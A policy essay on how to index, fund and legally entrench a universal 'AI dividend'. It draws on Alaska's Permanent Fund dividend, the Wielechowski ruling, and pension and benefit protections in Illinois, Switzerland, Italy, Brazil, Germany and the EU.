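A payment tied to share prices can fall quickly. Suppose a law sets the payment at 5% of a fund's value on a single day each year, and the fund's shares lose a quarter of their value in the two months before that day. The payment then falls by a quarter too.

Averaging the fund's value over several years slows the fall in the payment. If the fund's value had been steady for years before it fell and stayed at the lower level afterwards, a five-year average would reduce the payment by 5% of its original amount each year for five years. Alaska also averages over several years. Averaging gives people time to adjust, but it doesn't prevent the loss, and it delays gains. In the fast run, a five-year average of output per head, in constant prices, is 14% below the latest figure.

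Companies can also move their profits to avoid tax. Growiec and colleagues expect capital taxes to lead to tax havens and creative accounting unless countries cooperate. One response, which they take from a plan by Garman, is to base each company's contribution to a public fund on its sales in the country. Under another plan, by Larsen and colleagues, governments would sell permits to build robots and chips and pay out the revenue as a dividend. Companies would buy the permits before building anything, which makes this tax harder to avoid, but the plan relies on countries agreeing to limit production.

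Companies that move profits between countries can distort an index even if the tax is secure. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, mostly because multinational companies shifted assets onto their Irish books, which led the country's statistical office to create a modified measure of national income. A small country that tied its dividend to GDP could pay out a share of income that its residents never received.

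Taxing capital can discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood would rather tax consumption, land and monopoly profits for as long as most output goes to people. They also consider an economy in which AI systems own all the capital and people live on a tax on it. In one of their examples, capital grows by about 15% a year if the tax is 4% a year, and by about 7% if it is 11%. People receive more from the higher tax for about the first 14 years and less after that. The right choice depends on how much people value money now compared with money later, so a law that sets a share of capital income should leave some room to change the share.

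Capital income is also hard to define. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's measure of workers' share is about three points below the Bureau of Labor Statistics', mostly because the two cover different parts of the economy. The rest of income includes production taxes and the earnings of many self-employed people, so it isn't all capital income.

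Depreciation matters even more. Korinek and colleagues assume that 5 percentage points of capital's 11.5% yearly return go to replacing worn-out machines. In their extreme scenario, AI raises capital income by 81% before depreciation is subtracted and roughly doubles it afterward. A law has to name the official series it uses, because an official who could choose the series could change the payment without changing the rule.

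Companies can manipulate some of these measures. An AI company could charge very little for its AI and more for something it sells alongside, which would reduce both the measured income from AI and the revenue from a token tax. Total output is harder to manipulate, because the price of any one product has little effect on it.

Official figures are also published late and then revised. In August, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported the record low for the second quarter of 2026 as 52.9%, which statisticians later revised to 52.8%. That revision is trivial, but the delay matters when the economy is growing fast. If output grows by 15% a year, a payment based on year-old figures is 13% too small. The forecast-and-correction method proposed for Danish benefits would work here too.

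### A rule that combines a price floor with a share of output

A law could protect recipients in both runs by combining a price link with an output link:

target = u × average output per head over the last five years, in current prices

payment = the larger of the target and last year's payment raised with prices

The older figures in a multi-year average have to be converted to current prices. With 10% inflation and no real growth, a five-year average of unadjusted figures would be 17% too low.

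The table below shows how the rule works when output rises, falls sharply and then recovers. The share u is 1%, output was steady before year 1, and prices don't change. The last column shows a rule, similar to Britain's triple lock, that applies the higher of output growth and inflation each year.

| Year | Output per head | 1% of this year's output | Combined rule | Higher of the two growth rates |
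|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $110,000 | $1,100 | $1,020 | $1,100 |
| 2 | $120,000 | $1,200 | $1,060 | $1,200 |
| 3 | $90,000 | $900 | $1,060 | $1,200 |
| 5 | $105,000 | $1,050 | $1,060 | $1,400 |
| 8 | $135,000 | $1,350 | $1,150 | $1,800 |

A simple output link cuts the payment by a quarter in year 3, when people need it most. The triple-lock version prevents that cut but still raises the payment as output recovers, so by year 8 it pays a third more than 1% of output. The combined rule holds the payment at $1,060 from year 2 to year 7 and raises it again once the average has caught up, so the slump adds no permanent cost.

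In return, the government has to pay 1.18% of output in year 3 instead of 1%, and recipients wait longer for their share of a boom. A three-year average would pay $1,250 in year 8. In the fast run above, the combined rule with a five-year average pays about $4,020 in year 20. That is $640 less than the simple output link pays, but four times what a price link pays.

The floor works well with output, which rarely falls far for long. The same floor on a payment based on share prices would be much more expensive, because the government would have to keep paying the peak amount after every bubble burst. A safer floor for that kind of payment is the starting amount, raised with inflation.

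A drafter convinced by Growiec and colleagues' argument could also let u rise with capital's share of income, averaged over five or more years. If that share doubled from 40% to 80%, u would rise from 1% to 2%. Capital income figures are the easiest to dispute, so limiting how much u can change in one year would be sensible.

The last part of the rule deals with years in which the government pays less than the formula requires. Suppose the formula gives $1,060 and the government pays $1,000. The next year's calculation should start from $1,060, so that the shortfall doesn't lower every later payment. The next year's payment should also include the missing $60, adjusted for inflation so that the government can't save money by paying late.

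## Securing the money behind the formula

A formula in law sets how large a payment should be, but people may receive nothing unless the legislature also votes to release the money, which is called an appropriation. Alaska's legislators wrote a dividend formula into state law in the early 1980s and have never repealed it. In 2025 they appropriated enough for $1,000 a person. Bohrer (2025), in *Alaskans get money every year from the state’s oil wealth fund*, reports that the formula would have given about $3,800.

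Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend is the longest-running test of a universal payment from shared wealth. Most people who have lived in the state for a full calendar year qualify, and about 624,000 of its 741,000 residents received the 2024 payment, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. Someone who got every payment from 1982 to 2026 has received about $55,000 in total.

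### What the constitution protects

In 1976, shortly before the state began receiving large oil revenues, Alaskans voted to amend their constitution and create a savings fund. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties goes into the fund's principal, which the state can invest but cannot spend without another amendment. By April 2026 the whole fund was worth $89.3 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *The Fund*.

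The fund's income has much weaker protection. Under the 1976 amendment it goes to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". Legislators have kept it in a separate account, now called the earnings reserve, which they can spend by simple majority.

Alaska's first dividend law, passed in 1980, would have paid adults $50 for each year they had lived in the state since it joined the union in 1959. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that this denied newer residents equal treatment, so the legislature switched to equal payments. The first cheques, for $1,000, went out that June, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*.

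### How the formula worked

Under the formula, the corporation that manages the fund adds up the fund's net income for the last five financial years and takes 21% of the total. Half of that is for dividends. If the fund earned $15 billion over five years, 21% would be $3.15 billion, half of that would be $1.575 billion, and 630,000 recipients would each get $2,500 before administrative costs. Dividends therefore total slightly more than half of the fund's average annual income.

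Under the Alaska Statutes' *§ 37.13.140. Income* (2025), net income excludes gains on assets that the fund still owns. The dividend therefore depends partly on when managers sell assets, which would matter a lot for a fund that held AI shares for decades.

The state followed the formula until 2015. Payments rose from $331 in 1984 to $1,964 in 2000, fell to $846 by 2005, and reached $2,072 in 2015, so averaging over five years didn't keep them steady. But the formula served recipients much better than a price link would have. If the 1983 payment of $386 had risen only with prices, it would have been about $1,250 in 2025, a third of the formula amount for that year.

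### The 2016 veto and the court case

In 2016, Alaska's oil revenue was falling and the state had a large deficit. The legislature appropriated the usual formula amount for dividends, an estimated $1.362 billion, and Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut it to $695.65 million. Each person got $1,022 instead of $2,052. Overriding the veto would have taken three quarters of the legislature's 60 members, but legislators never voted on an override. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker said the cut was necessary to ensure future dividends.

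State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. Under the law, the corporation "shall transfer" the money for dividends, and they argued that this made the transfer automatic. The state replied that Alaska's constitution forbids setting revenue aside for a special purpose. The constitution's framers in the 1950s thought earmarking was "a fiscal evil" because they wanted the legislature and governor to weigh every use of public money against the others each year.

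In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the senator in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*. The 1976 amendment had exempted money going into the fund from the ban on earmarking, but not money coming out. Legislators could choose where to keep the income, but they couldn't commit it to dividends in advance. The court wrote that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". The governor could therefore veto part of it like any other spending, even though the statute seemed to require the full amount.

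Lawyers had seen this risk decades earlier. In 1980 the state's attorney general thought an automatic transfer was probably legal but said the court might disagree, and in 1983 the same office was more doubtful. As a precaution, legislators appropriated the money every year. Because they always appropriated the amount the formula set, the payments looked automatic, and the Supreme Court described them that way in passing in 1994. Thirty-four years of payments were evidence that the dividend had political support, but not that it was legally guaranteed.

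In 2017 Alaska's legislature abandoned the dividend formula without waiting for a veto. It spent about $670 million on dividends instead of roughly $1.5 billion, so each recipient got $1,100 instead of about $2,300, according to *How much would your PFD have been if Alaska weren't broke* (Anchorage Daily News, 2017).

### Sharing the fund with schools and roads

Legislators went further in 2018 and began using the fund's earnings to pay for public services. The rule they adopted now lets them draw up to 5% of the fund's average market value over the first five of the previous six financial years. For the year ending June 2027, the average was $79.9 billion and the draw was $4.0 billion. The draw now provides about two thirds of the state's general revenue.

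Legislators left the old dividend formula in the law and said they would deal with it later. The Alaska Statutes' *Sec. 37.13.145. Disposition of income* (2018) also limits dividends and the transfer to the general budget to a combined 5%. Since then, each dollar paid as a dividend has meant a dollar less for schools. The formula payment would have taken 59% of the draw in 2026, or $2.37 billion. Both rules are ordinary laws, but legislators have followed the limit, which funds their budget, and ignored the dividend formula, which competes with it.

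The table shows the result. Its shares up to 2024 come from the Legislative Finance Division's *PFD Payment/Person, FY19-25* (2025), and the last two come from the amounts legislators appropriated.

| Year paid | Dividend | Energy relief | Total | Dividend's share of the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1,600 | none | $1,600 | 38% |
| 2019 | $1,606 | none | $1,606 | 37% |
| 2020 | $992 | none | $992 | 22% |
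| 2021 | $1,114 | none | $1,114 | 24% |
| 2022 | $2,622 | $662 | $3,284 | 50% |
| 2023 | $1,312 | none | $1,312 | 25% |
| 2024 | $1,404 | $298 | $1,702 | 25% |
| 2025 | $1,000 | none | $1,000 | 18% |
| 2026 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,200 | 17% |

The draw grew by 47% over these years, so a shrinking fund can't explain the smaller dividends. Legislators also protected the principal better than the dividends. For the year ending June 2027, they moved $1.49 billion into the principal to offset inflation, more than twice what they spent on dividends.

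### What the 1982 payment is worth today

Alaska's first dividend, $1,000 in 1982, covered three years, 1980 to 1982, according to a note in the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Dividend Amount by Year* (2004). The full payment would be about $3,400 in 2026 prices, so one year's share was worth about $1,130, slightly less than the $1,200 that Alaskans received in 2026. Comparing the 2026 payment with the full 1982 payment would wrongly suggest a loss of nearly two thirds.

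The last formula payment, $2,072 in 2015, is a fairer starting point. It would be about $2,900 in 2026 prices, so recipients have lost nearly 60% since then. The 2025 payment was the smallest ever after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), though it was only slightly below the 1984 one. These conversions use national prices, which have risen somewhat more than Anchorage prices since the 1980s, so the long-run comparisons slightly overstate the loss.

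Most of the loss since 2015 came from cuts that a governor and then legislators made openly. Erosion could follow if $1,000 becomes the normal amount. The Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026) shows that budget analysts started their 2026 calculations from that figure rather than from the formula.

### Larger payments in election years

Brooks (2025) reports in *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* that since 2020, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. The 2022, 2024 and 2026 payments were all larger than the payments in the years before and after, as far as those are known. In *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer*, newspaper columnist Larry Persily (2026) compares the candidates who promise dividends every election summer to mosquitoes.

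The pattern covers only a few elections, and earlier ones don't fit it. The 2020 payment was the lowest in the table, the 2018 payment was slightly below the one in 2019, and Walker's veto came in an election year. Oil prices are another possible explanation. They were high in 2022, and in 2026 the US-Iran war raised the state's oil revenue, which legislators cited as the reason for the $200 of energy relief, according to KSTK's *PFD plus* (2026). Without that relief, the 2026 payment would have been the same as in 2025.

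When legislators bargain over the amount each year, it can also depend on a single vote. In 2022 the Senate voted for $5,500 a person and the House refused. Negotiators settled on $3,850, but paying that much required money from a state savings account, which legislators can use only with a three-quarters vote in each chamber. The House fell one vote short, according to the Peninsula Clarion's *After House balks at bigger figure, budget OK'd with $3,200 payout*, and the payment dropped by about $600.

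### Whether Alaska should restore the formula

Legislators who oppose the formula say the state can't afford it. Oil production has declined for decades, and the state has no income tax or statewide sales tax to replace the revenue. At $1,000 a person, the 2025 dividend cost $685 million, already more than any state department except education and health. Andy Josephson, a House Democrat, said in 2024 that paying the full formula would create a deficit of over $1.5 billion. Opponents also worry that legislators could empty the earnings reserve, the only source of the annual draw, which would leave nothing for dividends or services until the fund earned more.

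In June 2026, while running for governor again, Walker went further and proposed abolishing the dividend after a final payment of $10,000, according to *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (Stone, 2026). That payment would equal ten annual dividends of $1,000, but fewer than three at the formula rate.

People who want the formula back point out that it is still the law. Neal Foster, who co-chairs the House Finance Committee, calls the dividend Alaskans' share of their resource wealth. Brad Keithley, who campaigns on Alaska's budget, argues that cutting the dividend works like a tax that spares those most able to pay, including high earners, oil companies and workers who live in other states.

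I think Keithley is right that cutting the dividend hurts poorer families most. A family of four that gets $1,000 each instead of $3,800 loses $11,200, which is 22% of a $50,000 income but about 2% of a $500,000 income. An income tax raising the same amount would take far less from the poorer family. But the state would still need money to restore the formula, and in April 2024 the House refused even to advance an income tax bill (20–20) or a sales tax bill (17–23). Without new taxes, paying the full dividend would require deep cuts to services that poorer families also use.

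### Attempts to guarantee the dividend

An amendment to Alaska's constitution needs the support of two thirds of each legislative chamber and then a majority of voters. In 2021, after a dispute over the dividend nearly shut down the state government, a bipartisan working group recommended guaranteeing the dividend in the constitution and adopting a new formula that would give recipients half of the annual draw. The group wanted both to pass together with other budget reforms.

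In April 2024, the Alaska House voted 22–18 for a constitutional guarantee of the dividend, five votes short of the number needed (Brooks 2024, *Alaska House votes down constitutional guarantee for Permanent Fund dividend*). The amendment would have required the state to pay a dividend under whatever formula was in ordinary law. Opponents objected that the old, unaffordable formula was still in place, and supporters answered that legislators could simply change it. The guarantee was therefore limited, since any later legislature could have lowered the formula by an ordinary vote.

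Senators have pursued a smaller dividend instead. In 2025 all seven members of the Senate Finance Committee sponsored a bill to give recipients a quarter of the draw, about $1,420 each that year, according to the Juneau Empire's *With bipartisan support, Alaska Senate panel again proposes new ‘75/25’ PFD formula*. One of them, Jesse Kiehl, warned that the dividend was on a path to zero without an affordable formula.

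Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed the strongest guarantee in January 2026. The Alaska Legislature's *House Joint Resolution No. 30* (2026) would merge the principal and the earnings reserve into one fund, let legislators withdraw up to 5% of its average value a year, and send half of each withdrawal to residents "without appropriation". Legislators could still withdraw less than 5%, but every dollar they kept from recipients this way would also cut their own budget by a dollar. Half of the 2026 draw would have been nearly $3,000 a person.

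The legislature had not adopted any of these by December 2026. According to Keithley (2026), in *The fiscal amendment*, Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins wants an amendment that merges the two accounts and has said he would consider guaranteeing the dividend as part of a wider compromise. The fund's trustees also support a merger, but their version would protect the fund and not the dividend, because the legislature would decide how to spend the draw. Keithley opposes a merger on its own, because legislators could then keep drawing money in years of poor earnings, even from savings they can't touch now. He would accept a dividend of half the draw if it were guaranteed, although he calculates that it would average 29% less than under the old formula from 2028 to 2036.

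### Annual or standing appropriation

Under an annual appropriation, the payment is zero until legislators vote for something else. Sabbatini (2026) reports in *First the House budget had no PFD* that an early draft of Alaska's 2026 budget contained no dividend, as a placeholder. Supporters have to win a new majority every year, and a governor with veto power can still block the payment.

A standing appropriation is a law that releases the formula amount every year without another vote. US Social Security works this way, paying benefits from trust funds supplied by payroll taxes. People get the full payment unless legislators pass a law to reduce it. An AI dividend needs this protection more than Alaska's dividend does, because its recipients might have less bargaining power.

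The argument against a standing appropriation is the one the writers of Alaska's constitution made against earmarking. It is a good reason to choose an affordable formula and review it regularly, but a weak reason to renegotiate the whole payment every spring.

Drafters should first check whether their constitution allows a standing appropriation. Dunleavy's proposal had to change three parts of Alaska's constitution, including the ban on earmarking and the rule that money can leave the treasury only by appropriation. A bill that says money "shall" go to recipients isn't enough if another rule requires a yearly vote. The Sanders bill raises the same question. Constitutional protection would go further, but a standing appropriation in ordinary law already shifts the burden to those who want a cut.

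### Separate accounts and shortfalls

Alaska has always had a separate account for dividends, but money enters it only when legislators vote to put it there. A separate account protects recipients if the revenue flows in automatically and nobody can spend it on anything else. Legislators then can't free up money for other spending by cutting the payment. The drawback is that the account could be full while hospitals are short of money, or empty while the rest of the budget is in surplus.

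If an AI dividend shares a fund with public services, the law should fix each side's share. Otherwise, when the fund pays out less, dividend recipients usually bear the whole loss. Suppose Alaska's $4.0 billion draw fell by 10%, or $400 million, and legislators protected everything except the dividend. Spending on dividends would drop from $674 million to $274 million, and each person would get about $400 instead of $1,000. If the law instead gave the dividend half of the draw, dividends and services would each lose 10%, or $200 million.

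A reserve can cover a bad year if legislators can use it easily. Alaska's budget reserve holds about $3 billion, but the three-quarters vote requirement lets a minority block its use. When a vote to use it failed in 2021, recipients faced a payment of $525 instead of about $1,100, as the Juneau Empire reported. They eventually got $1,114. An AI dividend's reserve should release money automatically when revenue falls below a set level, up to an annual limit.

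The law also has to settle who pays if more people qualify than expected. In 2026 Alaska's House voted for a fixed total of $992.4 million, which it estimated would give each recipient $1,500. If 5% more people had qualified, everyone would have received about $1,430. The final budget instead provided whatever amount was needed to pay each recipient $1,000, so the state would cover the cost of any extra recipients. An AI dividend law could use the final budget's wording alongside an indexation rule.

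## Legal protection that binds later governments

A standing appropriation continues funding without a yearly vote, but the next legislature can repeal it as easily as the current one passed it. Entrenchment is legal protection that makes a rule harder to change than an ordinary law. The table lists the main forms, roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Legal form | Who can change it | Who can sue | What a court can order |
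|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | Any later majority | Recipients who get less than the statute provides | Payment of the statutory amount, while the statute lasts |
| Statute needing a special majority | The larger majority, or voters | Recipients, where courts review how laws pass | That an improper repeal has no effect |
| Contract or property right | Both sides by agreement, or the state if it compensates | The holder | Payment or damages |
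| Constitutional clause | A special majority, often with a referendum | Recipients, where courts can review laws | That a law is void, a deadline for a new one, interim payments |
| International obligation | The states that agreed to it, though one state can often leave | Individuals under a few treaties, otherwise only states or organisations | Usually a finding of breach |

The order is only approximate. A country can leave some treaties more easily than it can amend its constitution, and a constitutional clause that nobody can enforce in court may protect people less than a good contract.

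### Statutes

An ordinary statute binds officials but not later legislators. If an agency pays less than the law provides, recipients can usually sue for the difference. That doesn't help them once the legislature has changed the law, or if the constitution requires a separate vote on the money, as Alaska's Supreme Court found in *Wielechowski v. State*.

Some legislatures have tried to require a larger majority for later changes to a law. In New Zealand, lowering the voting age or lengthening Parliament's term takes 75% of MPs or a referendum. A simple majority could repeal this requirement and then change the rules it protects, but no Parliament has done so. In November 2022 MPs added a similar clause, with a 60% threshold, to keep water services in public ownership. Constitutional lawyers objected that a governing party shouldn't lock in its own policies this way, and Parliament removed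 the clause within weeks. A clause protecting an AI dividend would probably face the same objection.

California gives stronger protection to laws that voters pass by initiative. Its legislature can't amend or repeal such a law unless voters approve the change or the initiative allows it.

Special majorities also make improvements harder. The US Senate's budget rules keep Social Security out of the procedure that lets budget bills pass by simple majority, so both cuts and increases usually need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. This works well for Social Security because its payments already rise with prices. If a legislature gave the same protection to a flat $1,000 dividend, inflation would reduce the payment's value and the rule would make it harder to raise.

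### Contracts and property

Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid Social Security taxes for 19 years and began drawing a pension of $55.60 a month in 1955. The next year the United States deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and his deportation ended his pension under a 1954 law. He argued that the government had taken property he had earned.

In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Nestor by five votes to four. The majority rejected the comparison between Social Security and an annuity, a contract in which an insurer owes the buyer an income because the buyer paid for it. It reasoned that a worker's Social Security benefits don't depend on how much tax the worker paid, and that a doctrine of "accrued property rights" would stop Congress from adjusting the system as conditions changed. In the original 1935 act, Congress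 had also reserved the right to alter or repeal any part of it.

The court still barred Congress from taking benefits away on a "patently arbitrary" basis. Ten years later, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it held that welfare recipients must get a hearing before officials stop their payments. Neither rule would help against a law that froze everyone's payment. AI dividend recipients would have paid nothing in, so their property claim would be weaker than Nestor's.

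A government could instead create a real contract, for example by giving everyone an inflation-linked bond, but even that isn't completely safe. Many American bonds once promised payment in gold of a fixed value, which protected holders if the dollar lost value, but Congress cancelled that promise in 1933. John Perry demanded $16,931 in paper dollars for his $10,000 government bond. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not break the government's own promise, but it awarded Perry nothing because he hadn't shown that the change had reduced his buying power.

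People would have a stronger legal claim to shares they owned under universal basic capital than to a benefit. But the law that created the shares would also set their terms, and legislators could reserve the right to change those terms, as Congress did with Social Security in 1935.

### Pension clauses in Illinois, Switzerland and Italy

Illinois's constitution treats membership of a public pension scheme as an enforceable contract and forbids the state to diminish its benefits. By 2013 the state's schemes were around $100 billion short, and legislators passed a law reducing benefits, including the automatic increase of 3% a year. Retired workers and unions sued, and in May 2015 the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously struck down the whole law. The court rejected the state's argument that a financial emergency allowed it to override the clause, noting that the state had known about the shortfall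 for decades, had underpaid the schemes, and had just let a temporary income tax rise expire.

The Illinois ruling protected existing members only. People the state hired after 2010 get smaller pensions, which rise each year by 3% or half of inflation, whichever is lower. Legislators could do the same to an AI dividend by setting a lower rate for anyone born after a certain date, so a clause should require the same amount for everyone. The protected pensions rise by a fixed 3% a year instead of following an index, which is also risky. After 20 years, such a pension buys 22% more if prices rise by 2% a year, but about a third less if they rise by 5%.

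Since 1972 the Swiss constitution has required the government to adjust state pensions at least in line with prices. Changing that requires approval in a referendum by a majority of voters and of cantons. But Swiss courts must apply federal laws even if they are unconstitutional, so they could not strike down one that broke the rule. Voters can enforce the rule instead, because 50,000 signatures are enough to force a referendum on a new law.

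In practice Switzerland does better than its minimum, since pensions follow the average of a price index and a wage index, normally every second year. That average can still fall behind prices for a while. In 2023 pensions rose by 2.5% after prices had risen by 2.8%, and parliament refused to make up the difference. The refusal was defensible because pensions had outpaced prices over the longer run, but the clause doesn't specify the period over which pensions have to keep up, and a dividend clause should.

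Italy's constitution gives workers a right to adequate means in old age but does not mention indexation. During the debt crisis of 2011, the government cancelled the 2012 and 2013 increases on pensions above three times the minimum, about €1,400 a month before tax. The Constitutional Court struck down the freeze in 2015. It accepted that a government can limit increases, but found that this one had cited only the financial situation in its decree, without explaining why that outweighed the pensioners' rights.

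The government then refunded 40% of the missing increases to people with pensions of three to four times the minimum, a smaller share to those with up to six times the minimum, and nothing to those with more. In 2017 the same court upheld this, because the government had now given its reasons and protected smaller pensions.

### Brazil's payments by decree and by constitution

*When incumbents successfully retrench big and popular social policies* (Arretche and Souza, 2024) compares Brazil's four largest federal cash payments from 2010 to 2019. After a deep recession began in 2014, governments of the left and the right tried to restrain spending on all four.

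| Payment | What sets the amount | Real spending, 2014 to 2019 | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolsa Família, for poor families | Presidential decree | −19% | Lower average payments |
| Unemployment insurance | Rules linked to the minimum wage and inflation | −29% | Fewer recipients |
| Pensions at the minimum wage | Constitution | +15% | More recipients, higher payments |
| BPC, for poor people who are old or disabled | Constitution | +28% | More recipients, higher payments |

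Brazil's 1988 constitution sets the lowest state pension at the minimum wage and guarantees one minimum wage a month to people who qualify for the BPC. For most of the 2010s, a separate law raised the minimum wage by inflation plus past economic growth. Bolsa Família, which reached about 14 million households, had no such link, and presidents could set its payments, income limits and target number of families on their own. Families had no legal right to join, so they went on a waiting list when the budget ran out.

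By early 2020 inflation had cut the real value of the average Bolsa Família payment by 15% to 20% from its 2014 peak. Presidents sometimes raised payments, including six months before the 2014 election and shortly before the 2018 one. Open cuts were harder to sustain than erosion by inflation. In 2017 Michel Temer's government removed a million households at once, and media criticism soon forced it to retreat.

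Temer also tried to cut the link between the BPC and the minimum wage, which required a constitutional amendment and therefore the votes of three fifths of both chambers. A committee quickly dropped the most unpopular parts, but the bill still stalled. Jair Bolsonaro's pension reform, which passed in 2019, kept the link.

This is good evidence that executive discretion makes quiet cuts easier, but four programmes in one country can't show why. Arretche and Souza warn that causation might run the other way, if programmes with weak support are given weak legal protection. Brazil has amended its constitution more than 130 times since 1988, so the three-fifths requirement alone isn't much of a barrier. It seems to have worked mostly by forcing governments to propose the cut in public.

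The link to the minimum wage guarantees one minimum wage but sets few rules for how fast that wage should grow. In December 2024 Congress used an ordinary law to cap its growth at 2.5% a year above inflation, partly to slow spending on the benefits tied to it.

Brazil also has a law from 2004 that promises a basic income to everyone living there. It left the amount and the timetable to the president, and no president set either. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of a homeless man with a disability and ordered the government to begin in 2022 with people in poverty, but let it choose the amount.

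### Germany's right to a minimum

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court derives a right to a minimum income from the constitution's articles on human dignity and the welfare state. Parliament can't remove the principles in either article, even with a two-thirds majority. Someone in need can challenge their benefit in a social court, and if that court thinks the law is unconstitutional, it must refer the question to the Constitutional Court.

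The right took its modern form on 9 February 2010, when the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on Hartz IV, a benefit that had merged two older forms of support in 2005 (*Standard benefits paid according to the Second Book*, 2010). The judges objected to how the government had set the rate for a single adult, initially €345 a month, though they did not find the amount obviously too low. Officials had taken survey data on what poor households spent and made deductions for things like furs and gliders without checking whether those households bought any. They had also set children's benefits as a percentage of the adult rate, without basing that percentage on what children need.

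The court also rejected the index. Between surveys, the benefit rose with the value of state pensions, which depends on wages, contribution rates and population ageing. None of these measures what a poor household has to pay for food or clothes, so it told the legislature to change the method by the end of the year. The new calculation raised the single adult's rate from €359 to €364.

Asylum seekers gained much more from the same right in 2012. Germany had put them on a separate, lower benefit scale in 1993, partly to discourage people from coming. The law required the responsible ministry to review the rates every year and raise them if living costs made it necessary. This never happened, although prices rose by more than 30%, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Provisions governing basic cash benefits provided for in the Asylum Seekers Benefits* (2012). One of the claimants,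 who had arrived in 2003, was living in a shelter on €224.97 a month.

The court checks whether a benefit of this kind is evidently insufficient, and then whether the legislature can justify the amount with reliable, current data and a plausible calculation. It doesn't set the amount itself. The 1993 rates failed both tests, since they were about a third below ordinary benefits even after adjustment and came from a rough estimate of costs. The government could not justify them as a way to deter migration, because "human dignity may not be relativised by migration-policy considerations".

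Until a new law passed, the judges ordered the authorities to use the ordinary benefit rules, which gave the head of a household €206 for basic needs and €130 for personal ones, or €336 in all. The International Business Times' *Asylum seekers must get higher benefits* reported that around 130,000 people stood to gain and that Germans in need were getting €374. If the old rate had risen by 30% with prices, it would have been about €292. The rest of the increase came from replacing the original estimate with a real calculation. But the higher rates went back only to 2011, and only for people whose cases were still open, so nobody recovered the value lost to inflation before then.

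### What Germany has done since

In 2015 parliament tied asylum seekers' benefit rates to household surveys and, between surveys, to an index of 70% prices and 30% net wages. It also cut their wait for ordinary benefits from 48 months to 15. A year later it reduced the rates by €10 a month, on the grounds that people with uncertain prospects of staying didn't need to save for things like televisions and computers.

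The ministry then did not announce an increase for 2017, 2018 or 2019, according to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Asylbewerbergrundleistungen* (order of 15 April 2026). The ministry said it could not apply the index until parliament had reset the rates with newer survey data, and the bill to do that had failed in the upper house. Under the law, new amounts took effect only when the ministry published them, so without a notice the rates did not rise.

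In the 2026 order, the court found that parliament had broken the constitution by using 2008 survey data in 2018 and 2019. It held that two years was too long to leave a new survey unused, and that the failure of a political compromise did not justify the delay. Single adults had been getting around €15 a month too little, and children aged 6 to 13 at least €30 too little.

The court kept the unconstitutional rates in force for the period, so those affected have no claim to back payments, as the social-law attorney Gerloff (2026) points out in *Newsletter-04-2026*. A child went without roughly €350 in total. The case concerned one mother's benefits for September 2018, and the ruling came more than seven years later. If a government knows it will never owe arrears, it saves money by raising benefits late.

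The court also upheld the separate, lower scheme and the 15-month wait that applied then. Parliament has since lengthened the wait to 36 months, and the order didn't cover the longer wait.

An earlier victory was also only partly effective. In 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a 10% reduction for single asylum seekers in shared housing, because the government had no evidence that strangers in a hostel pool their food budgets as couples do (*Reduced 'special rate' of benefits for single adult asylum seekers*, 2022). The ruling covered people who had been in Germany for 18 months, and the authorities kept paying the lower rate to more recent arrivals. In *Weniger Geld in Massenunterkünften*, Eikmanns (2026) accuses the government of ignoring the judgment, and people still have to go to court one by one to get the full rate.

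Asylum seekers also lack the protection against cuts that other recipients have. When the formula gave a lower figure for 2025, a clause in the general benefits law kept a single adult's rate at €563, but the ministry reduced the asylum seekers' rate from €460 to €441. The general rate hasn't risen since January 2024, and Bertram (2026), in *Grundsicherung*, asks whether another year without an increase would be constitutional.

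### International obligations

Most treaties on social security require little. The International Labour Organization's main convention on the subject obliges countries to review long-term benefits after substantial changes in earnings or living costs, but not to raise them, and recipients can't sue under it. British pensioners living abroad sued under a stronger treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, and lost in the *Carson* case. Treaties between a state and an indigenous people can bind governments more strongly, as Canada's Supreme Court showed in its 2024 *Restoule* judgment.

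European Union law is much stronger, because national courts must set aside any domestic law that conflicts with it. In June 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany had broken EU law in 2022 by withholding benefits such as clothing from a rejected asylum seeker awaiting deportation. By then the EU had agreed on stricter rules that were about to take effect, according to ntv's *Kürzung von Leistungen bei abgelehnten Asylbewerbern ist EU-rechtswidrig* (2026).

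So one country can't easily rewrite an EU rule, but the member states can do it together, and the people affected by this rule had no vote in any of them. EU law still protects people while it is in force. In questions that the federal government answered in June (Bundesregierung, 2026), German members of parliament said that social courts had increasingly ordered authorities to pay full basic benefits, for the time being, to people whom a 2024 law excluded, because the courts think the exclusion probably breaches both the constitution and EU law.

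### Objections to entrenchment

Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Voters in 2060 may have better ideas about how to share the income from AI than legislators in 2027, who can't know what machines will cost or who will own them. The usual reply is that a government that does nothing also binds later voters, since a flat payment continues under the old decision while losing value each year. That supports indexation, but only indirectly supports making indexation hard to repeal. A better reason to entrench an AI dividend is that later recipients may have less power to defend it. An expiry date, say after 25 years, would answer some of Jefferson's objection, but it would also end the protection when recipients might need it most.

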